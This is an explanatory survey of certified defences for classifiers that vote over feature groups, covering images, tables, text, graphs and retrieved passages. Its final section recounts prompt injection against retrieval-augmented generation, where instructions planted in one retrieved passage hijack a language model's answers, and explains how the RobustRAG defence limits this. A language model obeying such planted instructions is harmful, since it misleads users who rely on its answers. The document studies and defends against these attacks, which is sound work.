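A program that classifies an input without certifying it can use fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure tests whether the votes for the top two labels could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin. If they could, it abstains; otherwise, it returns the leading label. At α = 0.05, it returns the leading label when the votes are 4,000 to 3,800 but abstains when they are 4,000 to 3,850.

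Sampling more votes makes abstentions rarer. On ImageNet, with α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12 percent of images when it used 100 votes, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000.

An attacker can cause abstentions even within the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that the original label still leads after the attack, but the lead may be so small that the program will usually abstain. To guard against this, a defender can certify a margin by requiring p_A − p_B to exceed 2Δ by a few percentage points. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own classifier, they counted every abstention as a success for the attacker.

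### The ideal ensemble and the groups actually drawn

The ideal ensemble takes a vote over all the feature groups, so its label is fixed for every input, though nobody can compute it exactly. The running program takes a vote over a sample of the groups and returns a label that is probably the same. Wang and Jia likewise define their ensemble by its exact vote shares and treat the sampled counts as an approximation.

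The certificate applies to the ideal ensemble. If an attacked input lies within the radius, the ideal ensemble still gives it the original label, but the program has to draw groups again for that input, which adds a separate chance of error. The program then returns the original label, abstains or, with probability at most α, returns a wrong label.

This affects how we should judge reports of broken certificates. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) discusses a reported attack on certified classifiers that its experiments could not reproduce. One possible explanation is that the attack evaluated the sampled classifier many times while refining the input, which can eventually turn up a wrong answer that is due only to an unlucky sample. Refuting a certificate requires a separate confidence bound showing that the ideal label has changed.

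If the program draws new groups after each input arrives, the attacker gains nothing from knowing the earlier groups. The proof already allows for an attacker who knows everything about the base classifier, and the new groups do not exist yet when the attacker chooses the false values.

If the program draws 10,000 groups once and keeps them, an attacker who knows the list can choose pixels that expose more of the groups. With k = 45, a rough calculation suggests that eight well-chosen pixels would expose about 42 percent of the 10,000 groups instead of 37.8 percent. In a list of 1,000 groups, where the number of groups containing each pixel is more uneven, they would expose about half.

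In the example with 8,900 votes for "7", exposing 42 percent of the fixed groups could leave "7" with only 4,700 votes, less than half. The eight-pixel certificate therefore does not apply to the fixed list. But the list is short enough to poll in full, so the defender can count exactly. If no pixel belongs to more than 700 of the 10,000 groups, the formula ⌊M/Γ⌋ gives a radius of at least 5 pixels. This radius is smaller, but it holds with certainty, even if the attacker knows the list.

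A predictable random number generator causes a similar problem. If the attacker can work out which groups the program will draw next, the draw is no longer independent of the attack. The ideal label is still safe within the radius, but the program may return a different label much more often than α allows. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* considers an attacker who can tamper with the generator while the defender computes a certificate. Such an attacker can make the certified radius too large or too small by changing the distribution of the noise.

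Hammoudeh and Lowd's disjoint groups avoid these problems because the ensemble polls every group for every input. Their certificates involve no α, no abstention and no secret draw, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same radius. They call their guarantee strictly stronger for this reason and because it also covers falsified training data. "Stronger" refers to the kind of guarantee, since a radius that holds with certainty can be smaller than one that only probably holds.

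## What certified budgets cost in accuracy

Smaller feature groups increase the maximum certified radius, but they give each classifier less information to vote on and split up features that are informative only in combination.

The combinations disappear quickly as the groups shrink. In the all-subsets ensemble, one feature belongs to a share k/d of the groups, while a given pair of features appears together in a share

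$$\frac{k(k-1)}{d(d-1)} \approx \left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^2.$$

Halving k, the number of features in each group, halves the share of votes that one perturbed feature can affect, but only about a quarter as many votes can then use a given pair of features. When Bryll and colleagues gave each tree 13 of 28 features, 21 percent of the trees on average had both features in a given pair. When each group has 45 of the 784 MNIST pixels, 0.3 percent of the groups contain a given pair.

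How much accuracy an ensemble loses by splitting features into groups depends on the data. Suppose the label is A when two yes-or-no features agree and B when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. A classifier that sees only one of the two features can do no better than guess, and adding more such classifiers doesn't help. The loss is much smaller for images, because a missing pixel usually has neighbours with nearly the same value.

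### How much redundancy the data must hold

With disjoint groups and two labels, a certified radius of r requires a lead of at least 2r votes. At least 2r groups must therefore predict the right label from their own features alone, plus one more for every group that votes wrongly. If two groups are wrong, certifying a prediction against changes to three features requires at least eight others to be right.

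A related limit applies to every classifier, voting or not. If two inputs with different true labels differ in at most 2r features, an attacker can turn both into the same input by changing up to r features of each. The classifier returns one label for that input, so it is wrong about at least one of the originals. For example, if a spam message and a legitimate one differ in six words, no classifier can be right about both when an attacker may change three words in each.

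Counting the useful features doesn't measure this redundancy. The journal version of the Feature Partitioned Forest paper, Calzavara (2021), reports how many features supply 90 percent of a random forest's feature importance on each dataset. The count was 173 pixels for separating handwritten fives from sixes and 54 for separating zeros from ones, yet fives and sixes were easier to attack. Importance can be spread over many pixels because each one is only weakly informative.

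### Group size in randomized ablation

The experiments below date from 2019 to 2024. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on MNIST by training a network for each of 20 values of k. The table adds the ceiling, which is the radius that a unanimous vote would reach:

| Pixels per group, k | Accuracy | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
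| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

The median radius is largest at k = 40 or 45. At k = 10 the votes are too divided for it to come close to the ceiling. At k = 60 it is one pixel below the ceiling, so even a perfect base classifier could raise it by only one pixel.

The best group size also depends on the certificate. When Hammoudeh and Lowd repeated the experiment with the improved certificate of Jia and colleagues, the best median rose to 10 pixels at k = 25, with 93.1 percent accuracy. The original certificate gave 6 pixels at that group size. Small groups produce more divided votes, and the improved certificate works better on these because it uses the runner-up's share as well as the winner's.

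Protection reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi's unprotected network classified 93.0 percent of the images correctly, while the ensemble with k = 75 classified 78.3 percent correctly and had a median radius of 7 pixels. Increasing k to 150 raised accuracy to 85.2 percent and reduced the median radius to 4 pixels.

Part of this loss comes from training. With 75 pixels visible, the base network was right on 99.3 percent of masked training pictures but only 74.1 percent of masked test pictures. It had memorised the training set, even though it almost never received the same masked picture twice. A larger network raised test accuracy to 75.2 percent. So the 15-point drop from 93.0 to 78.3 percent is not due only to the information that masking removes, and better training might recover some of it.

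On ImageNet, with 1,000 of 50,176 pixels per group, accuracy on 400 test pictures was 61 percent, compared with about 76 percent for an unprotected network. The median radius was 16 pixels over all the pictures and 33 pixels over the correctly classified ones. With 500 pixels per group, the two medians were 0 and 63. The overall median counts every misclassified picture as having a radius below zero, which pulls it down sharply when accuracy is close to one half.

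### Accuracy with disjoint groups

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their disjoint groups with randomized ablation on two image collections and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. Weather has 128 features, such as date and location, and a predicted temperature counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the actual temperature. Ames has 352 features of houses, and a predicted price counts as correct if it is within 15 percent of the actual price.

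For regression tasks, the ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions. With 21 models, the median is too high only if at least 11 predictions are too high. If three already are, an attacker has to raise eight more, so changing seven is not enough to make the median too high. The certified radius is the smaller of this seven and the corresponding number for predictions that are too low.

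The table gives the setting with the largest median radius for each method, using run-off voting for the images and the improved certificate for ablation:

| Data | One unprotected model | Disjoint groups | Randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 62.4%, radius 13 | 64.7%, radius 10 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 87.2%, radius 12 | 93.1%, radius 10 |
| Weather | 92.6% | 76.1%, radius 4 | 75.2%, radius 1 |
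| Ames | 88.1% | 65.5%, radius 3 | 67.2%, radius 1 |

Moving from an unprotected model to a feature-group ensemble raises the error rate about thirtyfold on MNIST, from 0.4 to 12.8 percent, and about eightfold on CIFAR-10. Hammoudeh and Lowd say the larger radii come with little loss of accuracy, which is fair for three of the datasets, but only in comparison with ablation.

Smaller radii reduce accuracy much less. An MNIST ensemble of five groups has a median radius of 2 pixels and classifies 99.5 percent of the images correctly. With 25 groups and run-off voting, the ensemble matches ablation's median radius of 10 pixels and classifies 96.1 percent correctly. On CIFAR-10, 40 groups reach a median of 10 pixels with an accuracy of 75.0 percent, ten percentage points higher than ablation at the same median.

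Most of the advantage of disjoint groups over ablation comes from the grouping rather than the type of model. The large gain on Weather was measured with boosted decision trees for the disjoint groups and linear models for ablation. With linear models in both methods, 15 disjoint groups still had a median radius of 3 and an accuracy of 76.2 percent on Weather. On Ames, the linear version had a median radius of 2, though the Ames figures are rough because the test set has only 293 houses.

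### Spacing the pixels

On images, the advantage depends heavily on even spacing. With 25 groups, evenly spaced pixels raised certified accuracy over random groups by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. With 115 groups on CIFAR-10, the largest gain was 5.8 points, since each group has only about nine pixels, too few to form much of a regular pattern.

Without the spacing, a feature-group ensemble can certify fewer images than ablation. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of eight pixels, 25 random disjoint groups with plurality voting certified 42.5 percent of the images, while ablation with 50 pixels per group certified at least half.

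Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried cutting each picture into square blocks and giving each model one block. This did much worse than random groups, partly because many blocks miss the middle of the picture. For Weather, where the order of the columns means little, regular spacing did better than random groups with 11 groups, worse with 21 and about the same with 31.

### Choosing the number of groups for a budget

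The best number of groups depends on the budget the designer wants to withstand. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with plurality voting:

| Groups | Pixels per group | No attack | 13 pixels | 26 pixels | 52 pixels | 130 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41 | 78.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 47.7% | 33.5% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 250 | 4 | 53.3% | 44.0% | 35.6% | 21.5% | 0% |
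| 1,024 | 1 | 33.0% | 29.7% | 27.0% | 21.7% | 11.1% |

In the last row, each model receives a single pixel, and the vote is still right about a third of the time. A classifier that always gives the same label would be right 10 percent of the time at every budget, so at 130 pixels the ensemble is barely better.

The median radius is 11 pixels for 115 groups and 4 for 250, but the 250-group ensemble certifies more pictures at 26 pixels. The median alone therefore doesn't show how the ensembles compare at larger budgets. A designer who knows the budget should choose the number of groups that gives the best certified accuracy at that budget on held-out data.

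Assuming a more limited attacker can recover some accuracy. When the attacker could change only one 5-by-5 square of a CIFAR-10 picture, two defences built for such patches certified 57.7 and 60.0 percent of the pictures. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble, whose guarantee covers any 25 pixels, adjacent or not, certified 41.0 percent. However, the first patch defence's certified accuracy depends on the patch's shape, and ranged from zero to 72.7 percent across the possible 24-pixel rectangles.

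### Computing time

On a desktop computer with one graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 0.007 seconds with 115 disjoint groups and 5.4 seconds with ablation. For a Weather record, the times were 0.0001 and 0.31 seconds.

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the difference in running time comes from the number of network evaluations. Each evaluation took roughly 60 microseconds in both methods, but ablation used 100,000 per picture.

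Training all 115 models one after another on CIFAR-10 took about 17 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for the single ablation network. On Weather, the ensemble was faster to train because decision trees train so quickly. An ensemble of 31 took under five minutes, while the ablation model took almost an hour and a half.

### Decision forests on small tables

For small datasets, a brute-force search can determine exactly which records' predicted labels an attacker can flip. Calzavara and colleagues did this for three datasets: 178 wines with 13 features, 569 breast-cancer records with 30, and 4,600 emails with 57. They used a fifth of each dataset for testing and allowed every method about 300 trees.

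They compared the flat version of their forest with Ho's random subspaces, using a random fifth of the features for each tree, and with an ordinary random forest, whose trees may use any feature. The figures are accuracy under attack:

| Data | Changed features | Feature Partitioned Forest | Random subspaces | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1 | 86.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Wine | 2 | 75.0% | 72.2% | 38.9% |
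| Wine | 3 | 61.1% | 44.4% | 0% |
| Breast cancer | 1 | 91.2% | 91.2% | 87.7% |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 85.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Breast cancer | 3 | 81.6% | 65.8% | 61.4% |
| Spam | 1 | 83.7% | 83.7% | 76.6% |
| Spam | 2 | 78.2% | 73.6% | 44.9% |

Random subspaces do as well as the guaranteed partition, or nearly as well, against one changed feature. The partition makes a large difference only against three changed features, where it adds about 16 points on both datasets tested.

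The wine results also show what happens when the data run out of redundancy. Calzavara and colleagues included a method that trains each tree against simulated attacks. On the wines, it learned to give the most common label every time, which is right for 73.8 percent of them whatever the attacker does. This beats the Feature Partitioned Forest's 61.1 percent at three changed features. The paper's text nevertheless claims that the forest was at least as robust as the other models at every budget. (The wine test set has only about 36 records, so each one counts for almost three points.)

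Only seven of the 13 wine features matter much. The forest used to defend against two or three changed features splits them all into 11 groups, nine of which contain a single feature. Its accuracy on unaltered wines was 88.9 percent, compared with 97.2 percent when five groups were used.

On the breast-cancer data, with 30 rounds of trees, raising the design budget from one feature to five increased accuracy from 15.8 to 81.6 percent when an attacker changed three features, and lowered accuracy on unaltered records by only about one point. In all the forests in the table, the best design budget was larger than the number of features the attacker changed, which leaves a margin for trees that were wrong before the attack.

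### Certified radius and observed attacks

Levine and Feizi's median certified radius on MNIST was 8 pixels, but their attack needed 31 pixels to change the label. This gap is hard to explain because nobody can run the brute-force search on image networks. They used the Pointwise attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs, and kept the best of ten runs on each of 275 images.

The same attack had to change a median of 9 pixels to flip an ordinary network's prediction, and 22 for the most resistant of the earlier defences in the comparison. For a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel, the median was only 4.

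Even a unanimous vote certifies only 11 pixels at k = 45, which leaves 20 of the 23 pixels between 8 and 31 uncertified. Jia and colleagues' tightness theorem shows that no better formula based on the vote shares can close this gap.

The certificate is probably quite pessimistic about this network because it allows for every exposed vote to change. Any 31 pixels expose about 85 percent of the groups. If changing 31 pixels brings a nearly unanimous vote to a tie with one rival label, only about 60 percent of the exposed votes have switched.

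But the attack may also be weak. On an ordinary network, it does about as well as a well-known attack that uses gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the output. That result may not hold against a vote, where changing one pixel shifts the score only slightly and sampling adds noise. Levine and Feizi did not adapt a gradient attack to their ensemble, partly because the votes have no useful gradient. An adapted attack might need far fewer than 31 pixels. However, the median of 31 includes attacks that only caused an abstention, so getting a wrong label could take more changes.

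The data therefore don't settle how much of the gap comes from a pessimistic bound and how much from a weak attack. On the small tabular datasets, brute force rules out a weak attack, so any gap comes from the bound. There, the bound that counts the features each tree tests ranged from exact for breast-cancer forests designed for four changes to useless for forests facing more changes than they were designed for. This bound uses more information than the vote counts available for a neural network, so the image certificates could be looser.

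### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a deployed model secure, and may even harm security by giving users false confidence. They accept the mathematics but object to treating a certificate as evidence that an input is safe. A certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The current label may be wrong, and the input may already have been attacked.

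An attacker can make a feature-group ensemble certify a false label. Suppose all 60 disjoint groups label a picture "7", which gives it a radius of 29. The attacker changes 45 pixels, each in a different group, and switches those groups' votes to "1". The altered picture now has 45 votes for "1" and 15 for "7", so the false label gets a certified radius of 15. A program that receives only the altered picture cannot tell from the certificate that anything is wrong.

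An attacker can flip a certified label only by changing more pixels than the original picture's certified radius. If the attacker can change at most 15 pixels, a certificate covering 15 pixels on the received picture proves that the classifier gave the original the same label. Cullen and colleagues grant this conditional guarantee, but point out that the shared label may still be wrong. Certified accuracy accounts for such mistakes on average. If 48 percent of representative test pictures are correctly classified and certified at 13 pixels, then at least about 48 percent of similar pictures will keep the right label under any 13-pixel attack, though the deployer doesn't know which ones.

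The budget is the harder assumption to defend. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker can bypass the guarantee with another kind of change, such as rotating the picture. Converting a guarantee from one measure to another also makes it much weaker. Jia and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with five changed pixels, counting a prediction as correct if the true label stayed among the top three. Their certificate covered 69.2 percent of the pictures, while one converted from an ℓ2 guarantee covered 9.0 percent. The objection is weaker for data such as separate sensor readings, where counting features is the natural measure.

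Cullen and colleagues also argue that publishing certificates helps attackers learn where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This advice is sensible for attacks beyond the certified radius, but publishing a certificate doesn't help an attacker within that radius.

They consider the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none, and accept that certificates can improve security. But they worry that people will read "guaranteed" as covering more than it does and neglect other protections. They also criticise the field for testing mostly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for rarely comparing how much computation different methods need. Hammoudeh and Lowd's tables and timings partly address that criticism, though only for two methods.

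Cullen and colleagues think that the lack of a certificate is currently the only reliable signal from certification in deployment. A program could, for example, send uncertified inputs to a person for review. With the CIFAR-10 ensemble whose median radius is 13 pixels, requiring a certificate at that budget could send almost half of the pictures for review, and some mislabelled ones would still get through.

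## What counts as one perturbed feature

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with three colour values. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the whole pixel as one feature, so an attacker who replaces all three values has perturbed one feature. If they had counted each colour value as a feature and assigned the values to groups at random, changing one pixel could have altered values in three groups. A certified radius of 12 colour values would then protect against only four changed pixels.

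As with overlapping groups, if each attacker action can affect up to u groups, a label that survives M changed votes survives at least ⌊M/u⌋ actions. Designers therefore try to identify everything one action can alter and keep it in the same group, though how well this works depends on the data.

### One column in every row

An attacker who captures one of the sensors in Hammoudeh and Lowd's example can falsify its column in every training row, and again in the record that the ensemble has to label. Their certified radius covers both. Let A_train be the set of columns that the attacker altered anywhere in the training table, and A_test the set altered in the new record. A radius of r guarantees that the ensemble trained on the altered table gives the altered record the original label whenever

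$$|A_{\text{train}} \cup A_{\text{test}}| \le r.$$

A column that the attacker alters in both the training data and the new record counts as one perturbed feature. For example, an attacker who falsifies columns 2 and 5 in the training data and columns 5 and 9 in the new record has perturbed three features.

The guarantee relies on the groups being disjoint and each having its own model. A corrupted column then affects only one model, whether the attacker altered it in the training table, the new record or both, so b corrupted columns affect at most b models.

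Masking the inputs of one shared model doesn't achieve this, because the model was trained on every column, and hiding a column at prediction time doesn't remove its effect on the weights.

In their 2023 experiments on the Weather data, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 35.1 percent of predictions against seven corrupted columns. The training table has more than three million rows, so the attacker may falsify about 21 million cells. A defender who counts columns would count all of these changes as seven perturbed features.

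An attack can also be counted in rows. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training rows among its models, so one fabricated row can affect only one vote, but one corrupted column alters every row and can affect every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe their method, which splits the columns instead, as the transpose of this one. In their method, one fabricated row can affect every vote because it gives every model a false example.

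The training labels are also a column, and every model uses it. The main guarantee assumes that the attacker does not change the labels, and the paper's supplement covers changed labels separately. A defender needs to know which columns come from the same source. If one weather station supplies temperature, pressure and wind speed, a random split may put them into three groups, and an attacker who controls the station could then change three votes. Keeping the station's columns in one group reduces this to one vote.

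### A patch of neighbouring pixels

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all next to each other. Levine and Feizi designed a defence against this kind of attack in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). Each vote depends on one connected region of the picture instead of scattered pixels, so a patch overlaps few of the regions.

The number of exposed groups follows from geometry. Suppose each group is a vertical band s pixels wide, with one band starting at every column of the picture and wrapping around at the edge. A patch m pixels wide overlaps a band if the band starts at one of the patch's m columns or at one of the s − 1 columns to its left. The patch therefore exposes

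$$m + s - 1$$

bands. If the groups are square blocks of s by s pixels, one starting at every pixel, the same reasoning applies to rows as well as columns, and a square patch exposes (m + s − 1)² blocks.

For a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide and high, this is how many groups an attacker can expose with 25 pixels:

| Groups | Number of groups | Exposed by a 5-by-5 patch | Exposed by 25 scattered pixels, at worst |
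|---|---|---|---|
| Bands 4 pixels wide | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Blocks of 4 by 4 | 1,024 | 64 | 400 |
| Blocks of 10 by 10 | 1,024 | 196 | 1,024 |
| Evenly spaced pixels | 180 | 25 | 25 |

When the groups are bands or blocks, 25 scattered pixels affect several times as many groups as 25 clustered ones. With evenly spaced groups, scattering the pixels makes no difference, because neighbouring pixels are always in different groups.

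The table is not enough to determine which design is better against patches. A 5-by-5 patch exposes a quarter of the bands but only 14 percent of the evenly spaced groups. However, each band contains 128 pixels, while an evenly spaced group contains five or six, so the bands' votes are correct far more often and the winning label usually has a larger lead.

Levine and Feizi certified about 57.6 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures against a 5-by-5 patch, with a classifier that was right on about 83.8 percent of unaltered ones. The best earlier method certified at most 30.3 percent and was right on 47.8 percent. There are few enough regions for the program to collect every vote, so these certificates hold with certainty. Collecting a vote from every region of a large picture is still slow. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that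 a later version reduced the computation by using vision transformers, neural networks that process pictures in small tiles.

A patch budget specifies a shape as well as a size. A rectangle 24 pixels wide and one pixel high exposes 24 + 4 − 1 = 27 of the 32 bands, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. The same rectangle turned upright exposes only four. This would explain why the defence's certified accuracy depends so heavily on the shape of the patch. The number of patches matters too, since two separate 5-by-5 patches can expose 16 bands, enough to bring a unanimous vote to a tie.

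Some patch defences are even more sensitive to the assumed size. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), a model defended with PatchGuard is tuned to one patch size and has no certified protection against even slightly larger patches.

### Inserted and deleted words

When an attacker replaces a word, all the other words keep their positions, so groups of positions work as they do for pixels. An inserted word shifts every word after it by one position. Suppose the text "claim your free prize today" is split into two groups by odd and even positions. The odd group has "claim", "free" and "today", and the even group has "your" and "prize". If the attacker puts "please" at the front, the odd group becomes "please", "your" and "prize", and the even group becomes "claim", "free" and "today". One inserted word has changed both groups, and with a hundred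 groups it could change nearly all of them.

TextGuard, by Pei and colleagues, avoids this by grouping words by their identity. A hash function turns each word into a number that looks random but is always the same for that word, and the remainder after dividing by the number of groups determines the word's group. "Free" therefore lands in the same group wherever it appears in the text. Each base classifier receives only its own group's words, sorted in a fixed order, so inserting or deleting a word changes one group, while replacing a word can change two, the old word's and the new word's. Sorting discards the original word order, so the classifiers can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

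*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that makes thousands of copies of a text and deletes each word of each copy with probability p. A language model classifies what remains of each copy, and the method takes a vote over the resulting labels. The remaining words stay in order, but the model doesn't receive their original positions, so this is not quite a feature-group ensemble, though it counts perturbed features in a similar way.

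If the attacker inserts one word, the random deletion removes it from a share p of the copies, and those copies look exactly like copies of the original text. With p = 0.9, the inserted word therefore affects only a tenth of the votes. After r insertions, a share p^r of the copies contains none of the attacker's words.

Deleted and replaced words need slightly different formulas. If the winning label had a share μ of the votes on the original text, these are its guaranteed shares after r edits, apart from a negligible rounding term. The last column applies to two labels with p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95:

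| Edit | Guaranteed share | Edits the label survives |
|---|---|---|
| r insertions | μp^r | 6 |
| r deletions | 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r | 21 |
| r replacements | μ − (1 − p^r) | 5 |

Replacement is the most damaging because it removes one word and adds another. In this example, the certificate covers any combination of five edits.

The formula for replacements is the same as the one for masking words independently. A defence that deletes words should therefore certify about as many replacements as one that masks them, and cover insertions and deletions as well. Huang and colleagues' experiments agree with this. On SpamAssassin's email collection, masking 90 percent of the words gave a mean radius of 5.09 replacements, and deleting 90 percent gave a mean radius of 5.03 edits of any kind. (One of the paper's tables labels these rows as Yelp reviews, but another lists matching figures under SpamAssassin.)

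Their own contribution is to vary p with the length of the text, because long texts remain recognisable after most of their words are deleted. On film reviews averaging 231 words, one setting keeps about 23 words on average once a review is long enough, so it deletes 90 percent of a 231-word review and 97.7 percent of a 1,000-word one.

The noise here depends on the input, because an inserted word makes the text longer, which changes the deletion rate and so the probability of every copy. Huang and colleagues account for this in their proof. For copies without the attacker's words, the ratio between the old and new probabilities depends only on how many words the copy retains, so they can compute the worst arrangement of votes for the winning label. The program then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r edits, and increases r until a combination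 fails the check.

Tuning the rate separately for texts of different lengths raised the mean radius on SpamAssassin from 5.03 to 12.35 edits, while accuracy fell from 97.8 to 96.9 percent. On Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts one of five star ratings, the same tuning raised the mean radius only from 0.75 to 0.77. Star ratings are harder to protect because neighbouring ratings are similar and the votes are more divided.

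A word here is any text between two spaces, so splitting "free" into "fr ee" counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits also ignores meaning. Inserting "not" into a review is one edit, but it may well change the correct label.

### Edges and nodes of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as social network accounts and the follower links between them. Each node also has features, such as the details in an account's profile. A classifier may label single nodes, for example as real or fake accounts, or whole graphs, such as molecules. Graph neural networks, the usual classifiers for this, work by message passing, in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours.

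An attacker can add or delete nodes and edges, or change a node's features. One new node can bring a thousand new edges, as when a fake account follows a thousand other accounts, so the defender has to decide whether to count nodes or edges.

Li and Wang (2025) propose two designs in *AGNNCert*, both based on hashing. In the first, the program joins the ID numbers of an edge's two endpoints into a string, hashes it, divides the hash by T, and uses the remainder to assign the edge to one of T subgraphs. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes but only the edges assigned to it. The graph neural network classifies each subgraph, and each result counts as one vote. As with words, hashing matters because a new edge goes into a predetermined subgraph without moving the others.

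Adding or deleting an edge then changes at most one vote. If the attacker injects a node with three edges, the node appears in every subgraph, but its edges lie in at most three of them. In the others it has no neighbours to send messages to, so it can't influence any other node. It can therefore alter at most three votes, though a node with a thousand edges could alter all of them.

Hashing by node lets an injected node influence other nodes in only one subgraph, however many edges it has. Every edge is split into two one-way edges, and the hash of a node's number decides which subgraph receives all of its outgoing edges. Messages travel only in the direction of an edge, so in every other subgraph the node receives messages but sends none. Li and Wang split the edges because dividing the nodes among the subgraphs would leave each node with a single vote on its own label.

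| Attacker's change | Votes at risk, hashing by edge | Votes at risk, hashing by node |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or deletes one edge | 1 | 1 |
| Injects a node with 3 edges | 3 | 1 |
| Changes the features of a node with 50 edges | 50 | 1 |

The last row has an exception when the attacker changes the features of the node that the ensemble is labelling. The proof shows that a node without outgoing messages cannot affect other nodes, but a node's own features help determine its own label in every subgraph, so all T votes may change. Li and Wang motivate their defence with fake accounts that edit their own profiles to avoid detection, but the bound does not cover such an edit when the ensemble is labelling that account.

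A network that labels whole graphs usually averages over all the nodes, so even an isolated node's features would affect every vote. With node hashing, Li and Wang prevent this by removing from each subgraph the nodes that belong to other subgraphs.

Like randomized ablation, AGNNCert uses one shared network, so its certificates cover test-time attacks. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, extend it to falsified training data with PGNNCert, which trains a separate network for each subgraph number. When they hash by edge, they also delete isolated nodes before labelling whole graphs.

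With node hashing, an edge between two accounts becomes two one-way edges, which may lie in different subgraphs. In a test-time attack on a single node's label, at most one of them can affect the label, because each affects only the node it points to. In a training-time attack on a network that labels nodes, both can affect the separately trained models, so a changed edge counts twice in the bound.

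On a collection of 1,113 protein graphs, half of them used for training, Li and colleagues report these certified accuracies against changed training edges:

| Changed training edges | Hashing by edge | Hashing by node | Models trained on random samples of graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 26.0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hashing by edge does better here because the attacker changes only edges. Hashing by node protects less against edge changes, but it also protects against injected nodes with any number of edges.

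The loss in accuracy can be small. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, Li and Wang report 68 percent accuracy with 80 subgraphs, compared with 72 percent for an unprotected network. Labelling the test products took 107 seconds instead of 1.1.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on CIFAR-10 pictures converted into graphs, with a node for each small region of similar pixels. With node hashing, it got 63.6 percent of the labels right and certified 49.8 percent against three changed training edges. These three edges are not comparable to the 13 pixels that Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble withstands at the median, because editing a few pixels may move the borders between regions and so alter several nodes and edges at once.

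### Passages that a language model retrieves

Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives a question together with documents retrieved for it. An attacker who gets one malicious web page into the results can control the answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) inserted instructions to the model into one of ten retrieved passages, and the open-weight model Mistral-7B then answered only 5 percent of a set of news questions correctly.

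The RobustRAG defence counts each passage as one feature, whatever its length. It divides the passages into disjoint groups, has the model answer the question separately from each group, and combines the answers. A malicious passage can affect only the answer from its own group, so b malicious passages corrupt at most b answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the program can take a simple vote. Inserting a passage into the top ten differs slightly from replacing a feature, because it also pushes the tenth passage out. To check an answer against b malicious passages, with one passage per group, the defender drops the last b passages, counts the remaining votes, and assumes that all b malicious passages vote for the runner-up. The answer is safe if the winner's remaining lead is larger than b. Suppose ten passages vote six to four for A and the attacker can insert one. If the tenth passage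 voted for B, A still leads six to three without it and is safe. If it voted for A, the lead shrinks to five to four, and the malicious passage can force a tie.

Larger groups give the model more text for each prediction, but an inserted passage then shifts the ones after it, as an inserted word does. With six passages in pairs, inserting one at the top turns the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) into (new, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5). All three groups change, although only one contains malicious text, so comparing votes before and after the attack doesn't help. Xiang and colleagues instead consider every position where the attacker could insert a passage, work out the resulting clean groups, and certify the worst case. This example has three different cases to check.

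A simple vote doesn't work for free-text answers, because a program that compares strings counts "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as two answers even though they mean the same thing. If eight clean passages produce eight differently worded correct answers, two malicious passages that both produce "Mount Fuji" win the vote. Having a language model merge the answers would also be unsafe, because a malicious answer could contain instructions to that model.

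RobustRAG solves this by voting on keywords:

1. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
2. Count how many answers contain each keyword, and discard the keywords below a threshold.
3. Have the model answer the question again, using only the remaining keywords and none of the passages.

A malicious passage can raise a keyword's count by at most one. If the threshold is two, "Fuji" cannot get through unless a clean answer also contains it. Keywords that two or more clean answers share always get through, and the attacker decides whether those that appear in exactly one do. To certify a question, the program tries every combination of the keywords the attacker controls and checks that the model's final answer is right each time. It stops if there are more than about 15 such keywords, since there would be tens of thousands of combinations to check.

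For longer answers, Xiang and colleagues choose one word piece at a time by vote. For each possible next piece, they add up the probabilities the model assigns to it given each group of passages. A probability is at most 1, so b corrupted groups can narrow the top candidate's lead by at most b.

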